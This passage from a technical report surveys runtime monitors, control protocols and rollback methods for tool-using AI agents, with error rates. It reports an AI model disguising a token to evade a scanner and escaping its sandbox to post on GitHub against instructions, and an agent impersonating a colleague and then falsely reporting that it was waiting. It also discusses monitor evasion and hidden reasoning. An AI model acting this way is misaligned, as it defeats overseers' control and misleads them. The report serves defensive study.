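| Event | Compliant run | Verdict | Violating run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An email gives Harlow's new account as 8830 | Undecided | The same email arrives | Undecided |
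| 2 | Harlow confirms 8830 by phone | Undecided | Harlow says by phone that it still uses 4471 | Undecided |
| 3 | The agent asks to pay 8830 | Undecided, so the payment goes ahead | The agent asks to pay 8830 | Violated, so the monitor blocks the payment |
| 4 | The run ends | Satisfied | | |

The compliant run stays undecided until it ends because the agent could still make an unconfirmed payment. The formula uses the same a on both sides, so confirming 4471 doesn't authorise a payment to 8830. Both runs would have satisfied a looser rule that required only some confirmation before any payment.

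Rules that require a later action are harder to enforce. If an agent must mark every invoice as paid after paying it, a monitor can't determine whether the agent has followed the rule until the agent updates the ledger or the run ends. If the run ends first, the monitor can report the omission, but there is no action to block.

Some rules also depend on elapsed time or running totals. A company might accept only confirmations from the past 90 days, or require a manager's approval once the payments on one invoice total more than $5,000. The second rule would catch the $8,000 bill split into two payments. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, explains that basic temporal logic can't add up amounts, but richer versions can.

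### AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing rules that software enforces while an agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. AgentSpec can also stop the run, carry out a preset action or have the model reconsider. The language has no operator for "earlier", so a developer would have to program the history check for Harlow's account into the condition.

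The team tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. Without AgentSpec, a household robot completed up to 79% of hazardous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With AgentSpec, it completed none, and its completion rate for safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. With the rules in place, a self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken the law or got stuck.

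The paper reports that the rules stopped over 90% of unsafe cases when a coding agent was given risky instructions. Its detailed counts show that they flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79%. The share reaches 91% only when the count leaves out two categories in which the agent hadn't written the bug it was asked for. On inspection, 58 of the flagged programs were harmless.

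Checking a condition took under 3 milliseconds on average, in runs of 10 to 25 seconds, although waiting for a person or model to respond takes longer. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks they were testing. The results therefore show that the language can express such rules, but not that a company would think of them before something went wrong.

### VIGIL

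Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, built a monitor that checks each new action against everything the agent has done so far. They designed it for *skills*, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that extend an agent. Skills often include rules in plain English, such as a requirement to validate a file before using it. VIGIL works in four steps:

1. Software turns each tool call into a *typed event* with an action, named arguments, a success or failure status and a short record of the output. Reading a file produces the same type of event whether the agent used a shell command or a dedicated tool.
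2. A language model translates the skill's rules into a few standard forms, such as "X must never happen", "X only after Y" and "Y must follow X". Ordinary software rejects any rule that it can't match to the recorded actions and arguments.
3. An *SMT solver*, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, tests each rule against the recorded facts.
4. If the pending call breaks a rule, VIGIL blocks it and identifies the event responsible.

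Write F for the facts of the run and R for what the rule requires. Then

F ∧ R cannot be true ⇔ the run violates the rule

In the violating Harlow run, F records that event 2 confirmed account 4471, that event 3 would pay account 8830, and that there were no other confirmations. R requires an earlier confirmation of 8830 for event 3. F and R therefore contradict each other, and the solver traces the contradiction to event 3. The company can then stop the run, ask a person, or restore the sandbox to a checkpoint and let the agent try another way.

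This reasoning assumes that anything missing from the log never happened. If a clerk confirms 8830 but the log omits it, VIGIL will block a legitimate payment.

The main test used 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with AgentSpec, with Progent, and with Claude Opus 4.6 reading the whole run and judging it directly:

| System | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
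|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL's false-alarm rate is exactly 10%, although the abstract gives it as below 10%. The team left out runs where it was unclear whether the agent had broken a rule, which probably made the test easier than real use. They also adapted the rival systems themselves and didn't give AgentSpec or Progent extra memory of earlier events. On AgentDojo, where a single action usually reveals the violation, all four systems caught at least 95% of violations. VIGIL's advantage therefore seems to come from rules that depend on earlier events.

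A 10% false-alarm rate would be a nuisance in an accounts department. If 0.5% of runs break a rule, VIGIL would raise about 100 false alarms and catch about 5 real violations in every 1,000 runs. In a separate study of 216 runs with published skills, a larger share of alarms were genuine (34 of 44). In one run, a skill from the data company Databricks told the agent to stop if a command-line tool was out of date. The agent carried on even though its version check didn't return the required result.

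The solver took 0.27 seconds per run on average. The total time was 4.38 seconds, nearly all of it used by the language model to write the rules, which a company could save and reuse.

### When the log lacks the evidence

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote and tested five general rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting something or moving money. They checked recorded runs against the rules using MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo, and 71.8% of the attacks in STAC, a collection of harmful sequences built from individually harmless steps. They also flagged 29.3% of AgentDojo runs without an attack.

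The false alarms occur because AgentDojo gives the agent one message from the user and then lets it work alone, so nobody has a chance to approve anything. A rule against payments without approval therefore flags every payment. In τ-bench, where simulated customers talk to the agent throughout, 52.5% of runs contain an explicit approval before the agent changes anything. A company that wants to enforce an approval rule must first add an approval step to the agent's workflow.

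More specific rules did better. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule against paying accounts that hadn't appeared in earlier account records cut false alarms from 44% to 24%, though detection also fell from 79.2% to 70%. But an attacker who can insert a false entry into those records can make a strange account look familiar. Rules should therefore rely on evidence from a source the attacker can't write to, such as the clerks' register.

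In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, one of the general rules fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at the final call, so the monitor could block that call only if it could hold it before it ran.

### Observing an action without being able to stop it

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) distinguishes between points where software holds an action until a monitor decides whether to allow it and points where the software only reports what happened. For example, a wrapper around a payment tool can hold a payment while the monitor checks it, but if the monitor is only notified after the payment has finished, it cannot stop the payment, however quickly it reads the notice.

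With a remote agent, the company often controls only the first step. Suppose the invoice agent delegates a payment to an agent run by an outside payroll firm. The company can hold the outgoing request, but after releasing it, the company receives only progress updates. It can ask the payroll firm's agent to cancel but can't force it to. The company therefore has to check the account before delegating, or keep the payment tool under its own control.

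Ferrando's software, AgenticRV, lets different kinds of monitor check the same agent. In one test, a temporal monitor checked that approvals and backups were recent enough, and a second monitor inspected the content and destination of reports. The test used seven scripted sequences, which contained six unsafe requests and 28 safe ones in total. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, but together they stopped all six and blocked none of the safe ones. This shows that the monitors can work together, but gives little evidence of how often they would catch unscripted mistakes.

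Another test showed that a rule can fail when the monitor is missing a detail. The rule allowed a report on an incident only after someone had approved that incident. When the monitor no longer received the incident number, it allowed a report on one incident after someone had approved a different one.

Ferrando proves that blocking prevents every action the rules forbid if four conditions hold:

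- Every such action passes through a point where software can hold it.
- The software checks and releases actions one at a time.
- The monitor rejects every action that would break a rule.
- A rejection or a monitor failure always stops the action.

The second condition is easy to overlook. If the agent submits both $4,000 halves of the split bill at once, each may pass the check against a $5,000 limit because the log doesn't yet contain the other.

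The company also has to separate attempts from completed actions. If a monitor records that the agent once tried to pay an unconfirmed account, the record remains true even if the software blocked the payment. A system that blocks payments whenever a violation is on record would then refuse all later payments, including valid ones. Ferrando solves this by keeping the attempt in the audit history and judging each new request separately.

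### Who writes and translates the rules

A solver returns the same verdict every time it is given the same log and rule, and a person can check why. Language models are less reliable at checking logs against rules. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) found that models acting as judges struggled with patterns of behaviour spread over time. This is consistent with the VIGIL test, in which Claude Opus 4.6 missed 24 violations.

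But the solver only checks the rule it receives, so someone has to foresee the harm, and some harms break no rule that anyone would think to write. Of the 483 STAC attacks, 136 ended in an action outside all five of Kekatos and colleagues' categories, such as changing a spam filter or a calendar. Rules can also conflict. If one requires an email to the supplier after every payment and another forbids email to outsiders, every payment breaks one of them. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) points out that some existing tools don't check for such conflicts.

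Translating tool calls into events causes further errors. Kekatos and colleagues first sorted tools by keywords in their names. They treated "ack" as a sign of approval, but it also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Fixing this and a similar mistake raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%. VIGIL missed a violation in which a script created an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between, because the log recorded only that the agent had run the script.

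Having a model write the rules saves work but introduces its own mistakes. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules, the results were worse than with hand-written ones:

| Agent | Result with rules written by o1 | Example of a bad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Caught 87.26% of risky code | Protected only the sensitive files named in its examples |
| Household robot | 95.56% precision, 70.96% recall | Banned all pouring, including watering plants |
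| Driving | Prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios | Limited speed in bad weather only in the fast lane |

The robot figures are hard to interpret because the paper also describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which is normally called recall. If recall was 70.96%, the rules missed about 29% of the risky cases.

Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote VIGIL's rules, is much newer than o1 but made a similar mistake. It turned a restriction on *bulk* calendar changes into one on all calendar changes, and VIGIL then blocked an agent from moving a single meeting. Lotfi and colleagues note that such tools can't guarantee that their rules are complete, consistent or faithful to the original text.

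*AgentLTL* (2026) avoids the translation by having people write rules directly in terms of tools and their arguments. *MENTOR* (2026) keeps model-written rules, but when it refuses an action, it tells the agent which step must come first or how to correct the arguments. *MENTOR* also uses a second model to turn plain-language results into facts, so a mislabelled result could still produce a wrong verdict. For a rule that guards payments, the company should have a person read the formal version and test it on a few compliant and violating runs, as in the Harlow table.

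### Predicting programs and restricting actions

No method can correctly determine for every program whether it could ever do harm, although examining scripts before they run and rejecting the harmful ones would be simpler. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will make a payment. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, makes a payment if the checker outputs "no payment", and stops without paying if it outputs "payment". Either output would be wrong, so no such checker can exist. Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 to show that no program can always determine whether another will eventually stop.

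A checker can still judge many programs correctly, or reject any it can't analyse to be safe. But an agent that writes its own code can produce any kind of program, and its next step also depends on a language model whose behaviour nobody can fully verify. *SoK* therefore treats monitoring during a run as a complement to advance verification, which it considers impractical at present for whole systems that contain a language model.

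The company can reduce the problem by limiting the operations available to the agent. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary operating systems offer general operations, such as opening files, connecting to networks and starting programs, which can be combined to do far more than a task requires. In the paper's proposed design, a manifest lists what the task needs, and the system creates only the operations for it. If the manifest doesn't mention the network, the agent has no command for reaching it.

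The invoice agent could have operations for reading an invoice, looking up a supplier, requesting a payment and sending a standard confirmation, but no way to run scripts. Every action would then appear in the log as an event the monitor can interpret. A coding agent can't work under these limits because it has to run new programs. Its developer can let it run them in a sandbox and check data and changes against the rules as they leave, though the monitor still won't have a full record of what happened inside.

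## Judging whether actions serve the assigned task

Written rules stop only the harms that somebody foresaw, so an agent can do damage while obeying every rule and using only the access its user granted. To catch this, a monitor has to judge whether the agent's actions serve the task. Language models can make that judgement well enough to block many bad actions, but when harm is rare, most of their alarms are false.

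### Harm that breaks no rule

Two of Anthropic's examples appeared earlier in this report. In one, an agent deletes emails that fit either of two descriptions, when the user meant only those that fit both. In the other, an agent relays a message through a calendar invitation. In a third example, an agent without access to the human-resources system works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage.

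Conventional security tools look for misused credentials, odd network traffic and suspicious words or commands. None of these would give the agents away:

| Example | Credentials | Traffic | Keywords | The fact that matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted emails | Valid mailbox access | Normal mail requests | "Delete", as the user asked | What the user meant by "and" |
| Calendar message | Valid calendar access | One edited invitation | Ordinary text | The company had withheld email |
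| Inferred salaries | Valid access to every document | Normal file reads | Nothing unusual | The company had withheld salary data |

The company could write a new rule after each incident, such as a ban on free text in invitations, but an agent that is good at finding workarounds will probably find another.

In the deletion example, the right action depends on what the user meant, which a monitor can't look up. It can detect that the request has two readings and that one deletes far more. Anthropic describes a similar case in which a user asked its coding agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The company's automated checker is meant to block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

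### What to compare an action with

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an action's content can't show whether the action is legitimate. One of them took all 45 injected tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, a benchmark for web agents, and found an ordinary reason a real user might request each one. For example, moving $30,000 in amounts under $10,000 looks like an attempt to avoid scrutiny, but someone making a down payment might do it to stay under a daily transfer limit. Such reasons may be rare, so content can still be useful evidence, though not conclusive.

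The paper proposes checking four properties at every step:

- Source authorization: the person or system giving the command has the authority to give it. A web page that claims to speak for an administrator does not.
- Task alignment: the agent's overall objective is one that an authorised person approved. A support agent investigating one user's failed login violates this if it starts changing password rules for the whole organisation.
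- Action alignment: each action serves the current objective. An agent that frees up storage by deleting the production database violates this.
- Data isolation: information stays with the users, sessions and tasks entitled to it. A legal research agent violates this if it learns a sealed witness's identity on Monday and mentions it to a lawyer on another case on Friday.

An agent's objective and its actions have to be checked together. If an email leads the agent to adopt a new objective, every later action may serve that objective, so checking the actions against it would miss the change.

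Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, use a different standard, *Intent Preservation*. The team, from Microsoft, has a model build an *Intent Profile* from the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration. If these conflict, policy outranks role and role outranks configuration. Write aₜ for the agent's action at step t, hₜ for the context at that point and P for the profile. C equals 1 if the action fits the profile and 0 if it doesn't:

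the run preserves intent ⇔ C(aₜ, hₜ, P) = 1 at every step t

The user's request is not part of the trusted standard, because users can be mistaken or malicious. The two definitions can therefore give different results. Suppose the agent in the deletion example is a mail assistant whose role includes deleting its user's emails. The extra deletions fail action alignment because they go beyond the request, but they pass Intent Preservation unless the profile also limits the agent to what the user asked for.

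The disagreement can also go the other way. If a clerk asks the invoice agent to plan a family holiday, the request falls outside the agent's profile, so carrying it out violates Intent Preservation. Under the four properties, the clerk is an authorised source and every hotel search serves the holiday, so the result depends on whether the company lets clerks set such tasks.

A monitor for the invoice agent should check actions against both the request, which mainly protects the user, and the profile, which mainly protects the company. Both checks require inferring what someone intended. Siu and colleagues accept this and point to existing research on recognising plans from behaviour, while Copty and colleagues don't assume that any monitor can judge consistency perfectly.

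### How a model-based monitor works

A model-based monitor is a language model asked to judge a record of an agent's actions against a standard. Copty and colleagues' monitor examines finished runs, using the profile, the user's request, the tool calls in order, their results, any changes to the environment and the final answer. It returns a score between 0 and 1, and a score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful runs but also flags more harmless ones. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) takes the score from a model's internal states instead of a written verdict.

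Anthropic's checker for Claude Code works before each action:

1. Ordinary software lets through tools that only read, and edits to files inside the project.
2. For anything else, a model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then answers yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the answer is to block, the model looks at the same text again and reasons about it before deciding.
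4. A refusal goes back to the agent with a reason, so that it can try a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person.

The checker has to consider what a command would do as well as how it is worded. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the checker evaluates the script. It also treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. For example, when a user said "cancel my job", the agent picked the job with the most similar name. The checker should block that cancellation, because the job might belong to someone else.

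Checking actions individually can miss a plan that unfolds over hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected a login token and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the token. In another run, its instructions were to post results only to Slack, but a public benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub.

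OpenAI paused internal access and built a monitor that checks the whole trajectory for signs that the model is bypassing a constraint. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

### Published error rates

Anthropic measured its checker on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees, 52 real cases of overstepping and 1,000 synthetic data leaks. The fast first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the second look cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of real oversteps missed from 6.6% to 17%. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The full checker missed 5.7% of the synthetic leaks.

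*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, from besthub.dev, describes a later, much harsher independent test with 128 scenarios about tasks such as cancelling jobs and restarting services. The test deliberately placed authorised targets next to unauthorised ones. The checker missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. Judging by the published counts, 51 of the 115 misses never reached the model because the software in step 1 had let them through. The model missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that did reach it.

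The two results are compatible. The harsher test was designed to be ambiguous, and another model labelled the actions, with some human verification. Anthropic's 52 cases were all refused by an employee or flagged afterwards, so they exclude oversteps that nobody noticed. A company whose staff give vague instructions should expect a miss rate well above 17%. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) offers a test for this, with 69 tasks based on real incidents, vague versions of each instruction, and fixed checks on whether the agent stayed within the intended target and scope.

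Anthropic has since given the checker more information about the code repository. It reports that the checker's miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%, but warns against treating 7% as the rate for real traffic. Anthropic also commissioned a test in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its newest models with the checker on. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average without the checker, so the test provides little evidence about how much the checker helps.

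Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. Users chose their mode, so some of the gap may be due to differences in users or tasks.

Copty and colleagues tested their monitor on 10,536 AgentDojo runs, including 2,480 in which an attack achieved its goal. They compared it with AlignmentCheck, an open-source monitor that judges actions against the user's request. At the threshold they report, their monitor caught slightly more successful attacks but raised several times as many false alarms. They prefer a measure that covers all thresholds, the chance that a random harmful run scores higher than a random harmless one. That chance was 94.9% for their monitor and 90.9% for AlignmentCheck. Only 97 of the runs contained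 no attack at all, so the false-alarm rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested whether monitors respond to authorisation or only to alarming operations. They kept each operation fixed and changed only the evidence of permission, such as an active or a withdrawn grant. Qwen3Guard, which screens for harmful content, allowed 72 of 80 forbidden operations. A general model, Qwen3.5-27B, classified all 160 cases correctly. It also did well on 1,215 access requests drawn from public examples for two permission systems.

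| Monitor | Tested on | Harmful or forbidden, missed | Harmless or permitted, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's checker | Tool calls by employees | 17% | 0.4% |
| The same checker, harsher test | Actions in ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| AlignmentCheck | AgentDojo runs | 8.8% | About 1.2% |
| Copty and colleagues' monitor | AgentDojo runs | 6.7% | About 9.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Access requests | 0.2% | 1.3% |

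The AgentDojo false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall. OpenAI gives no error rates for its trajectory monitor, but it reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior and missed only low-severity actions.

A low miss rate can also result from formatting errors. In one of Jing and colleagues' tests, a smaller Qwen model had to explain each decision in a set structure, and it let through none of the 80 forbidden operations. But 58 of them failed only because the software couldn't read the model's answer. The model also completed only 10 of 80 permitted operations. When the software forced the output into a valid format, the model still let through no forbidden operations and completed 71 of the permitted ones.

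### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose agents complete 100,000 runs a day and 10 of those runs are harmful. A monitor that detects 90% of harmful runs finds 9. If it also flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless runs, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are for harmful runs.

In general, if a share π of runs is harmful, the monitor detects a share d of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

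share of alerts that are true = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

For half the alerts to be true, there can be only 9 false alarms a day, so f has to be 9 / 99,990, or about 0.009%.

| False-alarm rate per run | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.4% | About 400 | 9 | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | About 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.009% | About 9 | 9 | 50% |

Reviewing 1,009 alerts a day at five minutes each takes 84 hours, the full working day of more than ten people. They would see about 111 false alarms for every true one.

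Anthropic's 0.4% is a rate per tool call, not per run, so it can't go straight into this table. Many benchmarks, including *DreamGuard* (2026), count a run as flagged if any step raises an alarm. If a harmless run contains 50 checked calls and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996^50, or about 18%. At that rate, about 18,000 harmless runs would be flagged each day.

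It is also hard to show that a monitor is good enough. A company would need about 33,000 harmless runs with no false alarms to claim, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below 0.009%.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. Anthropic's checker usually just makes the agent try another route, so a false alarm causes one retry. A company can tolerate many retries, but it can't have a person investigate every alarm, so it should reserve human review for actions that are hard to undo. If all 10 harmful runs are among 5,000 that make irreversible changes, monitoring only those 5,000 produces about 50 false alarms, and 15% of the alerts are true.

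A second check on flagged runs would help more if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Two independent checks that each flag 1% of harmless runs would both flag 0.01% of them. But two language models often make mistakes on the same runs.

### When the monitor shares the agent's mistake

If the agent interprets "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person" as two separate groups, a monitor built on the same model may do the same. Suppose the agent misreads one request in 1,000 and the monitor misses 10% of misreadings. If the errors are independent, the agent misreads one request in 10,000 without the monitor catching it. But if the monitor misreads the same requests as the agent, it catches none of these errors, even if it caught 90% of the mistakes in a benchmark.

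This arrangement is common. Anthropic, for example, uses a Claude model to check Claude. In one experiment, Copty and colleagues chose a classifier from a different family than the model that wrote the test cases, to rule out shared quirks. But in their AgentDojo experiment, GPT-4o was both the agent and the monitor, so the results can't show how much a different monitor would help.

Adding a different model introduces new mistakes. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one of the access requests, letting a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it. Jing and colleagues then added GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI model for applying written policies, and required both models to agree. This removed the wrong approval but raised wrongful refusals from 10 to 181 out of 767. Safeguard had trouble with indirect permissions. For example, it denied a user access to an expense claim she had submitted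 herself.

A company that wants to add a second monitor should test both monitors together on its own work and record which legitimate requests the addition newly blocks. The total number of blocked requests can hide these new refusals, because a new monitor may also allow some requests that the old one refused.

### Monitors that read hostile text

A monitor that reads web pages and emails is itself vulnerable to prompt injection. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that most guard models did well when the user's request was malicious but much worse when the malicious instructions came from injected text. Many also flagged harmless tool calls because the history contained an injection. An attacker who can't get a malicious tool call past the monitor might still be able to make it block legitimate ones.

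Anthropic removes all tool results from its checker's input. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious content. If a web page contains instructions for the agent to send its secret keys to an outside address, the checker doesn't receive the page, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for the keys to go there.

Removing tool results also removes evidence of where a value came from. Anthropic acknowledges that its checker can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. For the invoice agent, the checker would see a clerk's request to pay Harlow and a payment to the account ending 8830, but not that the account number came from an email.

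A company could have ordinary software give the monitor a source label, such as "account number: untrusted email", without the email itself. The monitor would then have the number's source without reading anything the fraudster wrote, but the label would have to stay attached to the number as it passes through the agent's memory.

### Delay and cost

A monitor that runs before each action can slow the agent down. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested eight versions of two model-based guardrails on agents that control robots. On safe tasks, the agents took 0.91 to 2.22 times as long as they did without a guardrail. An office agent may tolerate a doubled run time better than a robot, but the delay still adds up over hundreds of tool calls.

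Monitors that judge an agent's run after it finishes add no delay, and benchmarks such as *ATBench* (2026) test models on this task. But these monitors can't stop an action, such as a payment, before it happens. A monitor that checks the whole history before every action can, but over 200 steps it reads about 100 times as much text as it would by reading the finished run once. Saving the full prompt at every step increases storage in the same way.

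Anthropic saves money by running the slower check only on actions that the fast one flags. Both checks use nearly the same prompt, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first. In Copty and colleagues' design, a large model writes the Intent Profile once and updates it when the policies or configuration change. They suggest that a smaller model could then check each run, but they haven't yet tested how much accuracy that would lose.

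### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can reveal the purpose of an action. The OpenAI model that disguised a login token wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was doing so to get around the scanner. A monitor reading that text would have needed little judgement to recognise the evasion.

Anthropic's checker doesn't see the agent's reasoning, because the agent could use it to persuade the checker to approve a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. Including the agent's messages and the tool results made the checker worse at catching oversteps. The checker caught the most oversteps when it saw only tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, so it also sees the user's messages.

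This suggests stopping an agent when its reasoning includes a plan to evade a control, but not letting it continue just because its reasoning sounds innocent. A separate monitor can read the reasoning and raise alarms, without the power to overrule the checker that looks at actions. Anthropic regards the two kinds of monitoring as complementary, since a model's actions may still reveal misbehavior when it hides its reasons.

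The absence of incriminating reasoning is likely to become weaker evidence that a model's actions serve its assigned task. If developers penalise models for writing down bad intentions, a model can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by no longer writing them down, and the text alone doesn't show which has happened. Models may also come to do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

Even completely honest reasoning wouldn't have exposed the Harlow fraud, because the agent believed that the account on file ended in 8830 and would have written that in its reasoning.

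## Undoing a sequence of actions

No monitor catches everything, and the payment to account 8830 went out 22 days before Harlow's phone call. The company then has to restore the agent's internal state, reverse the workflow steps that the company controls, and repair the effects on other people. Current tools are good at restoring internal state. Reversing a workflow takes preparation before the agent starts, and some effects on other people will remain whatever the company does.

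### What a restore can fix

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

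Restoring the agent's context from before the renaming would end the waiting. But the account would still have the wrong name until someone changed it back in the chat system, and the colleague would still have a confusing message.

The paper covers 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 35 of them, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough. In 56, the error was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, so restoring to a point before it would often have discarded most of the work. A Claude model made these judgements by reading the logs, and nobody checked them by restoring the runs.

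### Framework, workspace and machine checkpoints

Wu and colleagues examined 12 agent systems and sorted their checkpoints by what each one mainly restores: the framework's own records (as in LangGraph), the agent's working files (as in the coding agent Cline), or a whole machine (as in E2B, which rents out isolated cloud machines called sandboxes).

| | What a checkpoint saves | When | What it leaves untouched |
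|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (framework) | Messages, intermediate results and the steps due to run next | After each round of scheduled steps | Files, running programs and outside services |
| Cline (workspace) | Every file in the project folder, linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands | Running programs, installed software, files elsewhere and outside services |
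| E2B (machine) | The sandbox's files and memory, including running programs | When the developer's code requests it | Everything outside the sandbox |

When LangGraph resumes from a checkpoint, it keeps the results saved there and runs all later steps again, including model queries and tool calls. The double payment described earlier happened this way. Cline keeps its copies in a hidden version-control repository, separate from the project's own. A user can restore the files, the task history or both, and restoring only one can leave them at different points in time. E2B briefly pauses a sandbox to copy it and later starts a new sandbox from the copy.

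A machine checkpoint covers the most, but it helps some agents more than others. A coding agent might have a database and a test server running in its sandbox, and restoring only the files would leave those programs working with data that no longer matches the files. Almost all of the invoice agent's important effects are outside its machine, in the company ledger, at the bank and in Harlow's inbox, so an E2B snapshot would add little to a LangGraph checkpoint.

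### Why a single transaction rarely works

Databases handle interrupted work with *transactions*, groups of changes that either all take effect or all don't. Suppose a bank moves money between two accounts. The database writes both changes to a log, followed by a record that commits them. When the machine restarts after a crash, the database completes both changes if the log contains the commit record and discards them if it doesn't. Other users never see the money missing from both accounts.

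A transaction can span several databases if they all support a shared commit procedure. A coordinator instructs each database to prepare its changes and guarantee that it can apply them. If they all do, the coordinator instructs them to commit. Each database keeps the affected records locked until it receives the coordinator's decision.

The invoice agent can't work like this. An instant payment has no prepared state in which it can wait for the ledger, and an email provider can't partly deliver a message. Even if every service supported a prepared state, they would have to keep records locked while the model worked or a clerk was away. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) adds that agents generate their workflows as they go, so nobody can list the steps of the transaction at the start.

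An agent interrupted partway through a task can repeat or skip an action when it recovers, whether it acts first or saves its progress first. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made a payment, sent a message or changed a resource, and interrupted each one between the action and the save. Recovery repeated or skipped the action in 90 workflows when the action came first and in 93 when the save came first. The interruptions were deliberate, so the test doesn't show how often such failures happen in practice.

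### Sagas

In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga* for long tasks that can't run as one transaction. Each step takes effect as soon as it finishes, and each has a compensation. Write T₁ to Tₙ for the steps and C₁ to Cₙ for their compensations. If the saga has to stop after step k, it runs

T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, a company should cancel a delivery before it cancels the order.

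Suppose a clerk spots the wrong account number just after the invoice agent has finished. The first two steps only read information, so the saga has four actions to compensate, starting with the most recent:

| Action | Compensation | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Email a confirmation to Harlow | Email a correction | Harlow has read the confirmation and may have closed the invoice |
| Mark the ledger entry as paid | Change it back to "unpaid" | The ledger's history shows both changes |
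| Pay $4,180 to account 8830 | Ask the receiving bank to return it | The money is gone unless the recipient agrees |
| Add invoice 2291 to the ledger | Cancel the entry | Harlow is still owed $4,180, but the ledger no longer shows it |

The last compensation is a mistake because the invoice was genuine and the agent recorded it correctly. The company should keep the entry and pay the right account. A saga needs a stopping point as well as a list of compensations, and here the rollback should stop at the state just after the agent added the invoice.

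Changing the entry back to "unpaid" is risky too. Another run of the agent could treat the invoice as unpaid and send a second $4,180 to account 8830 while the bank is still considering the request. A status such as "payment in dispute" would record what happened without making the invoice look unpaid.

Sagas are easier to undo when the hard-to-reverse steps come last. For instance, the agent could send its confirmations the next morning, after a clerk has compared the day's payments with the supplier register.

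### Compensating afterwards or holding effects back

Some research systems that build on these ideas let actions take effect and undo them if something goes wrong, while others hide the effects until a check has passed.

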